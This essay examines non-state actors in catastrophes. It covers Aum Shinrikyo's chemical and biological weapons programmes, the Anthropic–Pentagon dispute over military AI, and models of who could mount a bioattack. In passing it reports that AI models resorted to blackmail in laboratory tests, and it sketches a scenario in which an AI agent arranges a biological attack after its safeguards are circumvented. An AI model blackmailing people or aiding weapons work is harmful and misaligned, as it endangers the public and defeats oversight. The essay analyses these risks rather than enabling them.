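# Non-state actors in catastrophes: civil society, religious groups and companies as responders, watchdogs and threats

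## Who non-state actors are and what they do in a catastrophe

A non-state actor is a person or organisation that is not part of a government, such as a charity, a church, a company or an armed group. Non-state actors can cause disasters or help to end them. In the 1990s, the religious movement Aum Shinrikyo made chemical weapons and killed people with them in Japan. Two decades later, Christian and Muslim leaders in West Africa helped to stop an Ebola epidemic. Whether a group is religious, private or charitable is therefore a poor guide to whether it will make a catastrophe better or worse. It is more useful to know what the group controls and whether anyone can stop it.

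The best-known legal definition of a non-state actor comes from arms control. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004), which concerns the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, applies the term to any "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activities it covers. The UN's *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* explains that terrorists were the main worry but the Council chose a broader term. *Non-State Actors*, an entry in the UN's library thesaurus, repeats the Council's wording and refers readers to corporations, civil society, mercenaries and guerrillas. Military suppliers fit the definition awkwardly because they act under the state's authority while filling an order but on their own account when they refuse one.

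Definitions of the larger harms vary more. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, define a global catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly kill at least 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. A 2022 act of the US Congress, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, sets no number. It defines the term by events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation on a global scale, and its examples include severe pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes and emerging technologies. The act reserves "existential risk" for human extinction, whereas Rhodes and Kemp also include any drastic and permanent curtailment of progress. In what follows, a global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that seriously harms people across much of the world, and existential harm is extinction or a collapse of civilisation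 close to it.

No event in living memory has killed a tenth of humanity, so evidence about how churches or companies would behave in one has to come from smaller disasters. Most of the cases below come from such disasters.

How far does such evidence stretch? The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli spent decades arguing that a catastrophe differs from a disaster in kind as well as size. In the SSRC's *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay on Hurricane Katrina, he listed six differences, and several of them bear directly on who is left to help. Hurricane Hugo destroyed or badly damaged more than 90% of the homes on St. Croix, so people could not move in with relatives. The Mexico City earthquake of 1985, a major disaster, took less than 2% of the housing stock, and they could. In a catastrophe the emergency services lose their own buildings, local officials cannot do their jobs, neighbouring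 towns are in trouble too, and schools, shops, phones and places of worship all stop at once. (The other two differences concern the news media and national politics.)

Quarantelli found that people seldom panic and neighbours help one another in both disasters and catastrophes, but that organisations cope markedly worse in catastrophes. If that is right, a case about neighbours feeding each other is better evidence about a global catastrophe than a case about a charity flying in from abroad. A global catastrophe may also leave no unharmed country for a charity to fly in from.

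### Four roles

Non-state actors play four roles in these cases. One is the responder, who reduces harm once a disaster is under way. Quarantelli cites a study of a large plant fire in Canada that drew 348 organisations to the site, including eight voluntary agencies, four groups that formed on the spot and at least 52 private-sector bodies.

A watchdog monitors a danger that another body is responsible for and reports what it finds. In 2019, months before Covid-19 arrived, two non-profit centres and a commercial research firm scored countries' health security and concluded that no country was fully prepared for an epidemic or pandemic.

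A threat is an actor that causes or could cause the harm. It need not intend harm, since a careless laboratory can start an outbreak just as a malicious one can. A gatekeeper is a company that decides who may obtain or use a dangerous capability, as a DNA manufacturer does when it refuses an order for part of a virus.

One organisation can hold several of these roles at once. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, is an example, at least as the economics writer Noah Smith describes it in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (2026). It is a gatekeeper because it limits what customers may do with its models. It also publishes warnings. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that AI could put biological weapons within reach of a lone attacker, and that models from Anthropic and its rivals sometimes resorted to blackmail in laboratory tests. The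 company acts as a watchdog when it tests a rival's model, but not when it tests its own, because it is then checking itself, however honest the results. Smith's main fear is that an AI agent from a company like Anthropic could arrange a biological attack for an angry teenager who had got round its safeguards. In that thought experiment, the company would be a source of the danger even though nobody there wished harm.

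### The monopoly on force

Gatekeeping raises a harder problem when the customer is an army. The usual starting point is the German sociologist Max Weber. His *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) defines a state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within its territory. The word "legitimate" matters because private guards use force too, but they don't threaten any state's sovereignty, since they use it only as far as the state permits.

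Weber also made a less often quoted argument about equipment. Some older rulers had to share power with their followers because those followers owned the means of administration. The modern state took shape as monarchs expropriated these owners and brought the means of war, finance and administration under a single head.

Private control is a company's practical power to grant, limit or withdraw a technology on which others depend. A firm that sells a tank has little say over it after delivery, but a firm that operates a satellite network or an AI service may continue to decide what customers can do with it. In an ordinary disaster, Quarantelli notes, public agencies often requisition private equipment and staff without due process. Requisitioning works less well for a service that only the company's own engineers can keep running than it does for a bulldozer.

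A dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military AI brought the arguments into public debate. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, made the bluntest one in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. Amodei had likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson reasoned from this comparison that if a private company built nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every incentive to destroy it. He concluded that the closer AI comes to nuclear weapons in importance, the less a government will tolerate a company that claims the final say. Smith agreed, arguing in terms close to Weber's that a state can no longer make laws or protect anyone if a private militia can defeat it, which is why Americans may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun.

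The argument is strong against a company that could overpower the state, but it seems to me much weaker against one that only refuses to sell a weapon, because Weber's monopoly concerns the right to use force, and refusing to sell is not a use of force.

Thompson granted that current models did not yet rival the US military, so his conclusion rests on a forecast. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Smith quotes, conceded that companies probably should not set military policy by contract, but he thought the rational remedy was to cancel the contract. He believed that by threatening to ruin the firm, the government told every investor in the country that it would respect private property only until it wanted that property for itself.

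Bringing in more companies may not help much. *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*, a commentary in The Strategist, argues that even an oligopoly would concentrate power unacceptably, because AI that can write code might help build its own successor and turn a small lead into an insurmountable one. In *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) rely on neither side, because the Pentagon will seek the most fighting power the law allows and a company will seek its buyers' confidence. They argue that a public that objects to mass surveillance or autonomous warfare should get limits written into law. This is the most convincing position, but it depends on legislators acting, and until they do, whoever holds the contract will decide the limits.

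### Where governments leave gaps

International law has the same problem on a larger scale. Rhodes and Kemp recorded which treaties covered each of the main global hazards as of 2019. Some of it will have changed since, but coverage was very uneven. The body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons had around 500 staff and an inspection regime, while the convention against biological weapons had a support unit of three people and no means of verifying compliance. No treaty directly governed the development of highly capable AI. No global organisation had a mandate to manage the risk from supervolcanoes, although eruptions on that scale are far more frequent than globally catastrophic asteroid impacts.

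Non-state networks now work in many of these areas. Science academies and research institutions help review developments in biology for the Biological Weapons Convention. A network of volcano observatories linked 80 sites in 33 countries. Many treaties already cover nuclear weapons, but campaigners pushed states to go further, and Rhodes and Kemp credit one coalition with a pivotal part in the treaty that bans the weapons outright. In AI, companies and outside experts largely governed themselves, and not very thoroughly. A 2017 survey of 45 projects aiming to build highly capable AI found that only 15 did safety research.

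Non-state actors only partly fill these gaps. A network of observatories can share data but cannot order an evacuation. Expert groups can lose their funding when one sponsor leaves, and they may lack the legitimacy of a formal process. Rhodes and Kemp also want companies involved, but warn that it may be necessary to moderate the companies' influence.

Some officials would welcome more of this. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) draws on interviews with 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the UN and the European Commission, and others worked in civil society and business. The interviews ran from late 2019 into 2020 and lasted 30 to 80 minutes. Nathan and Hyams sorted the transcripts into themes: scepticism about existing arrangements, realism about power politics, belief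 in individual influence, and "governance outside of Government".

The scepticism was widespread. In late 2019, one government adviser feared that the world would take pandemic preparedness seriously only after something had happened, much as the United States had rethought homeland security after September 11th. Interviewees tended to put their hopes elsewhere. An expert on biotechnology policy wanted new forums, just below the level of regulation, where scientists and regulators could meet. Another interviewee pointed to codes of conduct, standards and norms, and a third said that investors, development banks, pension funds and insurers made the real decisions.

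Nathan and Hyams found their 16 interviewees through trusted contacts and referrals, and they do not claim that the group speaks for policymakers in general. The study records what insiders believed would work, which is different from evidence that it does. New state institutions, such as commissions for future generations, did not come up naturally in the interviews, and Nathan and Hyams wondered how far policymakers avoid proposing reforms to their own workplaces.

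The study's most useful distinction is between two reasons that risks go unmanaged. One is that busy people overlook them, which a persistent charity or a well-placed adviser can fix. The other is that states are competing for wealth or military advantage, and the study found no comparable way to fix this. One NGO director explained that a country that imposes safeguards alone may send businesses to countries without them.

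### Four questions for every case

A sect, a mosque and a satellite company have little in common, so comparing them requires asking the same questions of each: what it controlled, what it did, who could check it, and what happened afterwards.

An actor may control a stock of nerve agent, a congregation's trust or the off switch of a network. Governments, courts, customers, rivals and disaffected members can all act as a check on it. The effect of its actions is usually the hardest thing to establish. An epidemic that ends after clergy step in might have ended anyway, and if a warning prevents a disaster, there is no disaster to count.

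## Aum Shinrikyo, a religious movement that made chemical weapons

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement that began as a yoga class in 1984 and released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by the security scholar Bleek, describes the biological weapons programme the movement ran between those years as the most extensive yet found outside any government. That programme failed, but the movement's chemical weapons killed people.

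Japanese police gathered evidence for the sarin trials and took less interest in how the sect had developed its weapons. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, began visiting the sect's imprisoned leaders around 2008. *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the Japanese edition of the resulting study, reconstructs the chemical and biological weapons programmes largely from former members' memories. The prison allowed at most an hour per visit and no recordings, and the head of the biological programme, Seiichi Endo, never spoke to the team. Much of the account of his failures therefore comes from a colleague, the doctor Tomomasa Nakagawa, who saw the work only intermittently.

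### From yoga class to recognised religion

The founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, was a nearly blind acupuncturist who had failed to get into university. In 1985 a popular magazine ran a photograph in which he seemed to float in the lotus position, and recruits followed. He soon announced that the world was heading for ruin and that he had a mission to save it. At this stage he taught that spiritual practice could still prevent the disaster if he gathered 30,000 renunciates, followers who gave up ordinary life to join his communes. In 1987 he renamed the group Aum Shinrikyo and himself Shoko Asahara. By the end of 1989 he had about 4,000 members, of whom only 390 were renunciates.

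Renunciates cut off their families and handed over everything they owned. Newcomers could pay thousands of dollars to drink a vial of Asahara's blood, in which the sect falsely claimed Kyoto University had found unusual DNA. By 1995 the movement had more than $1 billion in assets, around 10,000 members in Japan and, according to *Chemical/Biological Terrorism*, about three times as many in Russia.

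Asahara lectured at universities, and many of his recruits came from them. Hideo Murai had studied astrophysics and worked for a steel company. Endo had done graduate research on viruses at Kyoto, and Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry. Some recruits were trying to explain odd experiences. Nakagawa had slipped into altered states of consciousness without any training, and Tsuchiya had asked a teacher about his sensations of déjà vu and found the answer unsatisfying. Aum offered an explanation for these experiences and later gave the recruits laboratories to work in.

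Aum's first crime was concealing the death of a follower who drowned by accident during training in September 1988, while the group was seeking legal recognition as a religion. Asahara warned his lieutenants that the group would lose momentum if the news became public, and asked what they thought. Nobody argued for reporting the death, and they burned the body. A friend of the dead man, Shuji Taguchi, knew what had happened and decided to leave, so early in 1989 five senior members strangled him on Asahara's orders. Toshihiro Ouchi, one of the five, later testified that Asahara always assigned crimes to several people at once. The men watched one another, and each assumed that someone else would object if the act were wrong.

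Two months after the murder, Aum applied to the Tokyo government to become a religious corporation, a status that brought tax breaks and legal protection from state interference. Applicants had to show that people could freely join and leave. Officials turned Aum down at first because parents of under-age renunciates had complained. Followers then confronted the officials, sent protest letters, held demonstrations and threatened to sue the governor. The government gave in and granted Aum the status that August.

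In October 1989 a weekly magazine began a seven-part exposé, and hundreds of families called its offices. Some of them formed a victims' association and hired a lawyer, Tsutsumi Sakamoto, who discovered that the university had never tested the blood. In the early hours of 4 November, Asahara's men broke into Sakamoto's home and killed him, his wife and their one-year-old son.

### The election and the failed biological attacks

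Asahara stood for parliament in February 1990 with 24 of his followers. He won 1,783 votes out of about half a million, and none of the 25 candidates won a seat. The campaign cost around $7 million. One of Sakamoto's killers ran off with another $1.5 million, and many renunciates who had gone out to canvass returned to their old lives. In March, Asahara blamed a conspiracy of Freemasons and Jews, and the belief spread within the sect that unenlightened people were not worth saving.

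Danzig and colleagues report that Asahara had resolved to hasten Armageddon in 1989, before this defeat, and that he reasoned ahead of the vote that losing would be a sign from God to go ahead with destruction. While planning Sakamoto's murder, he had also asked which poison was the strongest, and Murai had answered botulinum, a bacterial toxin that paralyses the nervous system. Bleek treats the defeat as the apparent trigger for Aum's decision to start an apocalypse instead of merely surviving one, but it probably did more to close off the alternative to violence than to suggest violence.

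Endo's team tried to make the toxin that spring and produced an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid, but a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no sign of illness. They released it anyway near targets that included parliament, the Imperial Palace and two US naval bases, and nobody outside the sect noticed. Asahara had summoned his followers to a seminar on the remote island of Ishigaki, where he promised them safety from a coming disaster. About 1,000 went and many became renunciates there, so the attack helped the sect recruit even though it failed.

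That autumn the police arrested three Aum leaders for fraud over a land purchase, unaware that the sect was building a chemical weapons plant on the site. The leaders thought the arrests meant a raid was coming and dismantled their facilities. They returned to biological weapons in 1992, this time anthrax, but had only a vaccine strain. When they released it from a building in a residential part of Tokyo in 1993, neighbours complained of a foul smell. Police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack two years later.

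Tsuchiya's chemical work went better, and he was making sarin by 1993. The sect also built a factory to produce it in bulk. Danzig and colleagues first believed that the factory had made a little sarin, but concluded in their second edition that all the sarin the sect used came from the laboratory. Nakagawa told them that the sect would have managed mass production within a few more years. The laboratory still made kilograms of nerve agent, which would ordinarily take the backing of a state, according to the National Academies' *International Case Studies* (2024).

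### Matsumoto and Tokyo

On 27 June 1994 Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto. The targets were three judges hearing a case against the sect, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*. All three survived, but eight other people died. Japan's domestic security service, the Public Security Intelligence Agency, cites trial records for the eight deaths and 140 injuries in *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*. The National Academies give five deaths, which is too low. A police laboratory found traces of sarin six days after the attack, but no one acted against Aum. That winter the sect killed a man in Osaka with another nerve agent, VX, and the police there did not recognise the cause of death.

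By March 1995 the police were at last preparing to raid the sect, and Asahara knew it. On the morning of 20 March his followers released sarin in five carriages on three subway lines that all passed through Kasumigaseki, the government district. Paramedics and emergency doctors did not recognise nerve-agent poisoning, and victims' clothing contaminated more than 200 ambulance and hospital staff. A police institute identified the poison by 11 a.m. but did not tell the hospitals, which learned of it from television. A doctor who had treated the Matsumoto victims saw the news, recognised the symptoms and alerted hospitals in Tokyo.

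Two days later the police raided Aum's headquarters near Mount Fuji, carrying a caged canary to detect gas, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*. They made hundreds of arrests but did not find Asahara until 16 May. Before then, members tried and failed to gas a railway station with cyanide, according to ICT's *The Anti-Semitism of Japan's Aum Shinrikyo*. Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his disciples in 2018.

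Sources give either 13 or 14 deaths in Tokyo, depending mainly on the date of the count. The Japan Times (2020) reported that 13 victims had died by the end of 1996. The fourteenth, Sachiko Asakawa, was bedridden with severe brain damage and died on 10 March 2020, at 56. *1995 Sarin Attack Survivor Asakawa Dies* (2020) attributes her death to the sarin. The security agency's page still gives 13.

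The injury figures differ because they measure different things. The National Academies report that 3,227 victims went to hospital and that doctors admitted 493 of them. The security agency's figure of more than 5,800 is the number of people the state accepted as victims and paid under a law to compensate those harmed by Aum's crimes. News reports now often give a figure of more than 6,000, as does Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026). Nobody can say exactly how many of these people the gas harmed. According to a 1995 newspaper account that the National Academies quote, hospitals coped well with the truly injured, and the strain came from the many patients whose symptoms were psychological. The number admitted is probably a better guide to serious poisoning than the number compensated.

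### Why the chemistry worked and the biology did not

Danzig and colleagues conclude that chemical weapons are probably easier for a terrorist group to obtain than biological ones. Part of their explanation is skill. At the launch of the first edition, which Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) covered, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. Such knowledge is called tacit because people pick it up by practice and can't easily write it down. Tsuchiya was a trained chemist working within his own field. Endo was a virologist trying to grow bacteria, and his virus research had not given him that feel. (Dario Amodei and others fear that AI could now fill such gaps.)

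Secrecy made this worse. A handful of leaders did most of the sensitive work themselves, including driving the trucks, which kept the programmes hidden but left Aum with few of the skills it needed. It also preferred to make things itself even when buying them would have been more efficient, partly to avoid leaving a trail. Danzig and colleagues expect other groups to face the same dilemma, because any outside expert they bring in could reveal their plans.

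The team was also hasty. Bleek describes a group that had a short attention span and moved to large-scale production without evidence that it had a dangerous organism. Aum's leaders were also pursuing earthquake machines, giant mirrors in space and uranium for a nuclear bomb.

Asahara's authority both helped and hindered the weapons programme. He could start and fund it without asking anyone, which a more democratic sect could not have done. But the people with the power to decide were badly placed to judge the science, and they exaggerated their progress to please him. After repeated failures, Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time, apparently without considering that his own staff might be the problem.

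Aum kept going because it tolerated failure. Accidents did not deter its members, and the failed attacks had almost no consequences for the sect because nobody outside had noticed them. Violence also became harder to give up. Each crime implicated the people who committed it, and Bleek thinks the early, smaller crimes weakened their inhibitions about the later ones.

Analysts disagree about how reassuring Aum's biological failure is. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argued that if a group with such money and dedication could not do it, killing on a mass scale with germs may be far harder than many had alleged. Bleek partly agrees, since Aum probably never had a dangerous strain and would have faced several further obstacles if it had. But he attributes much of the failure to bungling, which a later group might avoid. Danzig and colleagues go further and read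 the failures as a warning, because the same people eventually succeeded with sarin after years of mistakes. Rosenau's inference is sound for biological weapons, but it leaves out Aum's chemical program, and a government that judged the sect by its results in 1993 would have dismissed it.

### Why the police came late

The authorities had many warnings. After Sakamoto and his family vanished in 1989, investigators found an Aum badge in their home, and he was known to be pursuing the sect. About four months after the Matsumoto attack, soil from beside an Aum building tested positive for a breakdown product of sarin. Other inquiries showed that the sect had been buying large quantities of the chemicals needed to make sarin.

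The police still chose not to confront the group. The National Academies, drawing on a 1995 US Senate inquiry, give the sect's religious status as the main reason, because the law on religious corporations barred the state from investigating a registered group's "activities or doctrine". They say the police's full reasoning is unknown, but suggest two other influences. Japan had no law against making nerve agents, so possessing the means to make them was not in itself a crime, and Aum met any challenge with lawsuits and aggression.

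Aum's religious status explains only part of the delay. Police still arrested three of its leaders over a land deal in 1990, and investigating a missing family or testing a jar of slime did not require examining Aum's doctrine. It seems more likely that the law gave officials a respectable reason to avoid an unpleasant fight like the one Tokyo's officials had lost in 1989.

The caution mattered because Aum proved easy to disrupt. Danzig and colleagues found that policing was strikingly lax, but that even occasional investigations, or the fear of one, set the weapons work back considerably. The land-fraud arrests had shut down both programmes, although the police did not know that either existed. Yuji Nakamura, a lawyer for survivors and bereaved families, told ABC News that the subway attack could have been prevented. A raid after the soil test would probably have prevented it.

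Raiding the group also carried risk, since Asahara ordered the subway attack partly to disrupt a police raid he knew was coming. In 1989 the police would have faced a group with ropes and syringes, but by 1995 it had nerve agent and had already used it.

### What Japanese law did next

A Tokyo court ordered Aum's dissolution as a religious corporation in 1995, on the legal ground that it had broken the law and clearly done serious harm to public welfare. It was the first order of its kind. Jiji Press' *オウム解散命令の記録廃棄 「永久保存」対象外、06年に* (2022) reported that the court threw away the records of the case in 2006.

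Dissolution ended the sect's legal status, but its members could still meet and worship. In January 2000, an independent commission put Aum's remnants under surveillance, using a separate law on organisations that have committed indiscriminate mass murder. The commission has renewed the order every three years since. *いわゆるオウム真理教に対する観察処分の期間更新決定（８回目）の概要* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Justice, sets out what the latest renewal requires of the successor groups, mainly Aleph, Hikari no Wa and a group around a member named Yamada. They must report their members, property, websites and business accounts to the security agency, whose officers may enter their premises. The commission reasoned that Asahara still had absolute influence over the groups' activities six years after his death.

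In September 2026 the Public Security Examination Commission tightened its restrictions on Aleph, barring it for six months from using 15 of its sites and from accepting gifts of any kind, according to the commission's *決定の概要* (2026). In November the agency asked for a ninth renewal of the surveillance, as Saitama Shimbun's *オウム真理教の観察処分更新請求* (2026) reported. The groups have persisted under surveillance, and Aleph still attracts more than 100 new members a year, many of them young, by the agency's count.

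In 1989 the threat of a lawsuit was enough to win Aum its recognition. Japanese courts have since become more willing to dissolve religious bodies. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld an order to dissolve the Unification Church, the first such order over civil wrongs to become final (Jiji Press, *Japan Top Court Upholds Order to Dissolve Unification Church*, 2026). The judges held unanimously that the order did not violate freedom of religion.

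### Did Aum want to end the world?

*Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) treats Aum as a rare example of terrorists who sought to destroy human civilisation. Kallenborn and Ackerman write that Asahara came to believe he had to bring about the apocalypse and would emerge from it as a new Christ, and that his followers attacked to set off a cataclysmic war. They place Aum among groups that think a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can replace it.

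Mark Juergensmeyer, a scholar of religious violence, reached a different view after interviewing members in and out of jail. According to FJehn's summary of his findings in *Who shapes global risk?* (2026), members expected outsiders to start a nuclear war. They believed that Aum would help them survive it and that they would then rebuild the world and hold power in Japan. In this reading, the talk of apocalypse gave members' lives meaning, and the aim was never to kill everyone.

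The two accounts differ mainly on whether Aum meant to start the catastrophe or only to survive it, but they are closer than they first appear. Kallenborn and Ackerman also say that many believers of this type expect a chosen few to survive. Aum's leaders behaved as if they had plans for afterwards. They gave one another the titles of a government in waiting, with ministers of finance, defence, and science and technology.

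The evidence is mixed on whether Asahara meant to start a catastrophe or only to prepare for a war begun by others. In 1990 he gathered his followers on a distant island while his men released what they believed was a deadly toxin around Tokyo, which is hard to explain as preparation alone. The sarin attacks had more practical targets, three judges in Matsumoto and the police in Tokyo. Asahara may have wanted both things at different times. Danzig and colleagues describe him in 1990 as pursuing violence and ordinary religious growth side by side. Interviews with members are limited evidence of his aims, because about a dozen people around him carried out the attacks and other members' beliefs may be a poor guide to what those dozen intended. Members interviewed afterwards also had good reason to describe their hopes as modest.

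A group's aim affects which weapons it would want. A sect that means to rule Japan needs the country to still exist, so it has reason to avoid any weapon that it could not survive or contain, while a group that wanted everyone dead would not. Kallenborn and Ackerman make a similar point about RISE, a radical environmental group that hoped to repopulate the earth with its own members and therefore needed the planet to stay habitable.

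Writers on existential risk often cite Aum as evidence that some organised groups want to kill everyone. If Juergensmeyer is right, the sect was instead willing to kill a great many people for power, and these writers lose their best-known example. The difference matters much less for the police. Asahara's beliefs about the end of the world changed several times in ten years, but the police could discover the murders and the chemical purchases whatever he believed.

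## Small groups or powerful institutions as the greater threat

Writers on catastrophic risk disagree about whether small groups or powerful institutions are the greater threat. Aum Shinrikyo was willing to kill on a huge scale but never had the means. Some states and companies own things that could harm people across much of the world, though they have no wish to use them that way. The answer matters for policy because monitoring sects and lone individuals takes different measures from restraining arms makers, oil companies and AI developers.

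### Who would press the button

Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, complained that researchers had studied dangerous technologies closely but had hardly looked at the people who might use them. To identify those people, Torres imagined that everyone on Earth had a button that would end humanity. To press it knowingly, a person would have to be suicidal, because nobody would survive, and would also have to want everyone else dead. That rules out most of the actors people usually worry about. North Korea and al-Qaeda want to change the world to suit themselves, so they need humanity to survive. Even suicide bombers generally die for the benefit of their own group.

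Five types of agent remained. A superintelligent AI might destroy humanity in pursuit of some unrelated goal. Ecoterrorists might want to save the planet from people, and some religious terrorists believe that the world must perish to be saved. "Idiosyncratic" actors, like the two students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999, have private grievances. Rogue states qualify only because Torres also counts a permanent loss of humanity's prospects as an existential catastrophe, and a global tyranny could cause that without killing everyone.

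The list is less frightening than it looks. Torres found no notable group that wanted both to die and to kill everyone else. Heaven's Gate, a sect that expected a spacecraft to collect its members, ended in 1997 when 39 of them killed themselves, but they didn't attack anyone else. Torres thought the Columbine killers would plausibly have pressed a button that killed everyone. A real weapon, however, would take years to build and probably require help. Kallenborn and Ackerman accept that, among 8 billion people, at least a handful must want humanity to go extinct. They are somewhat reassured that every way of causing extinction is much harder for one person than for a group, and that a group needs a shared ideology.

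Torres expected climate change and species loss to produce more apocalyptic movements, and said that many people already held apocalyptic beliefs. In a 2010 poll, 41% of Americans said that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050.

Justin Meggitt, a scholar of religion, thinks researchers use the word "apocalyptic" far too freely. In *The Problem of Apocalyptic Terrorism* (2020), he objects that they treat it as a synonym for "religious", lump very different movements together, and assume that a belief about the end of the world always comes first and governs everything else a group does. He would like them to abandon the idea of apocalyptic terrorism, but he expects they won't, so he asks for a narrower definition. According to FJehn, who summarises this debate, members of the Islamic State argued among themselves about the apocalypse, and the group's emphasis on it rose and fell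 with its fortunes.

Meggitt's objection considerably weakens Torres's forecast, though not the basic point that a few people would like everyone dead. A belief that four in ten Americans hold is no use for identifying the few who are dangerous, and growth in the number of believers is weak evidence of growth in the number of killers.

### Three routes to catastrophe

Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three ways terrorists could cause existential harm: a direct attack, sabotage of protective measures, and what they call systemic harm.

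A direct attack is the hardest way for a small group to threaten humanity. Of the weapons that exist today, only engineered microbes could plausibly let such a group do it alone, because a contagious disease spreads by itself. The disease would have to be both very deadly and very contagious, and keep spreading despite quarantines and vaccines. Terrorists could never collect enough nuclear weapons to threaten humanity themselves, so they would have to trick states into using theirs, perhaps by making a warning system show an incoming strike. They would need deep knowledge of the system, and frightened leaders would have to react as the group hopes, which is likely only during a crisis.

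Sabotage takes much less skill. In *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, a shorter version of their argument published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine a huge asteroid heading for Earth and a rocket ready to deflect it. The day before impact, the leader of a spiritual group in Los Angeles, who believes a higher power sent the asteroid, drives a truck full of fertiliser explosive onto the launch pad. Only half of the explosive goes off, but repairs will take three weeks. A fairly ordinary terrorist could do this, but it would matter only if an asteroid were coming and no second rocket were ready. Blowing up a climate summit would achieve much less, since governments could hold another one.

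Attackers can cause systemic harm without wanting a global catastrophe. After a biological attack, governments might restrict research so heavily that scientists lacked the tools to fight a later, worse pandemic. A country intent on revenge might cut the budget for everything else, including planetary defence, or remove the safeguards from a powerful AI system to hunt down the attackers. The less capable attackers are, the more luck they need to cause such harm. A crude assassination could start a war between great powers, but only in very unusual circumstances, while a nuclear bomb in a city would need less luck and far more skill.

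Kallenborn and Ackerman judge the likelihood of existential harm from terrorism "extremely low" in the near to medium term, because every route to it needs either extraordinary capability or an extraordinary coincidence. They call their assessment preliminary and give no figure. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) makes a rough estimate from past studies of chemical and biological terrorism, which suggested that an attack ten times as deadly is about a third as likely. It extends that pattern to 5 billion deaths and assumes one attack a year and a one-in-ten chance that such a disaster ends in extinction. The resulting annual risk of extinction is about one in 700,000. Because the pattern comes from small attacks and is extended to one millions of times larger than any on record, the estimate is best read as a sign that the risk is small.

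In the second and third routes, an asteroid or a government that overreacts does most of the killing, rather than the terrorist. The harm a small group can cause therefore depends heavily on how well large institutions behave.

### Why resources count for so much

Most people who might attempt a biological attack have few resources, but a small number have a great many. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a simple model to examine which sort of person would probably be behind an attack if one happened. In the model, an attacker must complete every step in a chain, from having the idea, through making and testing a weapon and avoiding arrest, to operating on a large scale.

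An actor's chance of passing each step rises with its resources along an S-shaped curve. The chance stays near zero until the actor has roughly the resources the step requires, then climbs steeply and levels off near certainty. Resources follow a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones and the strongest have far more than the rest.

Some invented numbers make the effect easier to see. (They are illustrative and do not come from Sandberg and Nelson.) Suppose an attack takes six steps. A weak actor has a 0.3 chance of passing each one, and a strong actor has a 0.8 chance. The chance of passing all six is the single-step chance raised to the sixth power:

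- weak actor: 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007
- strong actor: 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

The strong actor is less than three times as likely to succeed at each step but about 360 times as likely to complete them all. If each weak actor tried as often as each strong one, weak actors would have to outnumber strong ones by more than 360 to one to be the likelier source of an attack. Sandberg and Nelson similarly find that the expected culprit is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous.

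But that advantage can shrink sharply. The ratio falls from 360 to about 17 if the weak actor's chance at each step rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and to about 19 if the chances stay the same but the number of steps is cut from six to three. Sandberg and Nelson warn that weaker actors can quickly overtake stronger ones as the number of necessary steps falls. They also find that the hardest step limits success the most. An actor with a 0.8 chance at each of five steps and a 0.01 chance at the sixth succeeds about 0.3% of the time, and perfecting the five easier steps would raise that only to 1%.

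Multiplying the chances in this way assumes that the steps are independent, so that among actors with the same resources, passing one step doesn't predict passing the next. But people differ in ways that money and equipment don't capture. Suppose the weak actors average 0.3 because a talented tenth of them manage 0.8 at every step and the rest manage about 0.24. The group would then succeed about 2.6% of the time, about 36 times as often as the simple multiplication suggests, and the strong actor's advantage would shrink to a factor of about 10. Dependence can also lower the chance of success, for example if a botched test alerts the police. An actor whom nobody notices can also try again, and three independent attempts at a step with a 0.3 chance give about a 0.66 chance of passing it.

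The example also assumes that strong and weak actors are equally keen to attack, and a model of their ability can't be used to estimate how often they would try. States have the most resources, but they usually also have the most to lose from a disease that would spread back to their own people.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that the hardest step by far in creating a novel disease is testing whether it will spread in the wild. Spread depends mostly on the organism's environment, so nobody can calculate it from the organism's genes. An attacker would have to test the organism in nearly real conditions, which Montague estimates is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. He concludes that only a well-resourced actor who set out to do harm could create a novel disease with global consequences. He presents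 this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says attributed most of the danger to the many biohackers and graduate students. Sandberg and Nelson found nearly the opposite, so the two papers agree more than he thinks.

Montague reached his enormous multiple by argument, not measurement. His case is also about new organisms, whereas a known virus is already proven to spread. He thinks the world would recognise and contain a known virus, but it could kill a great many people first.

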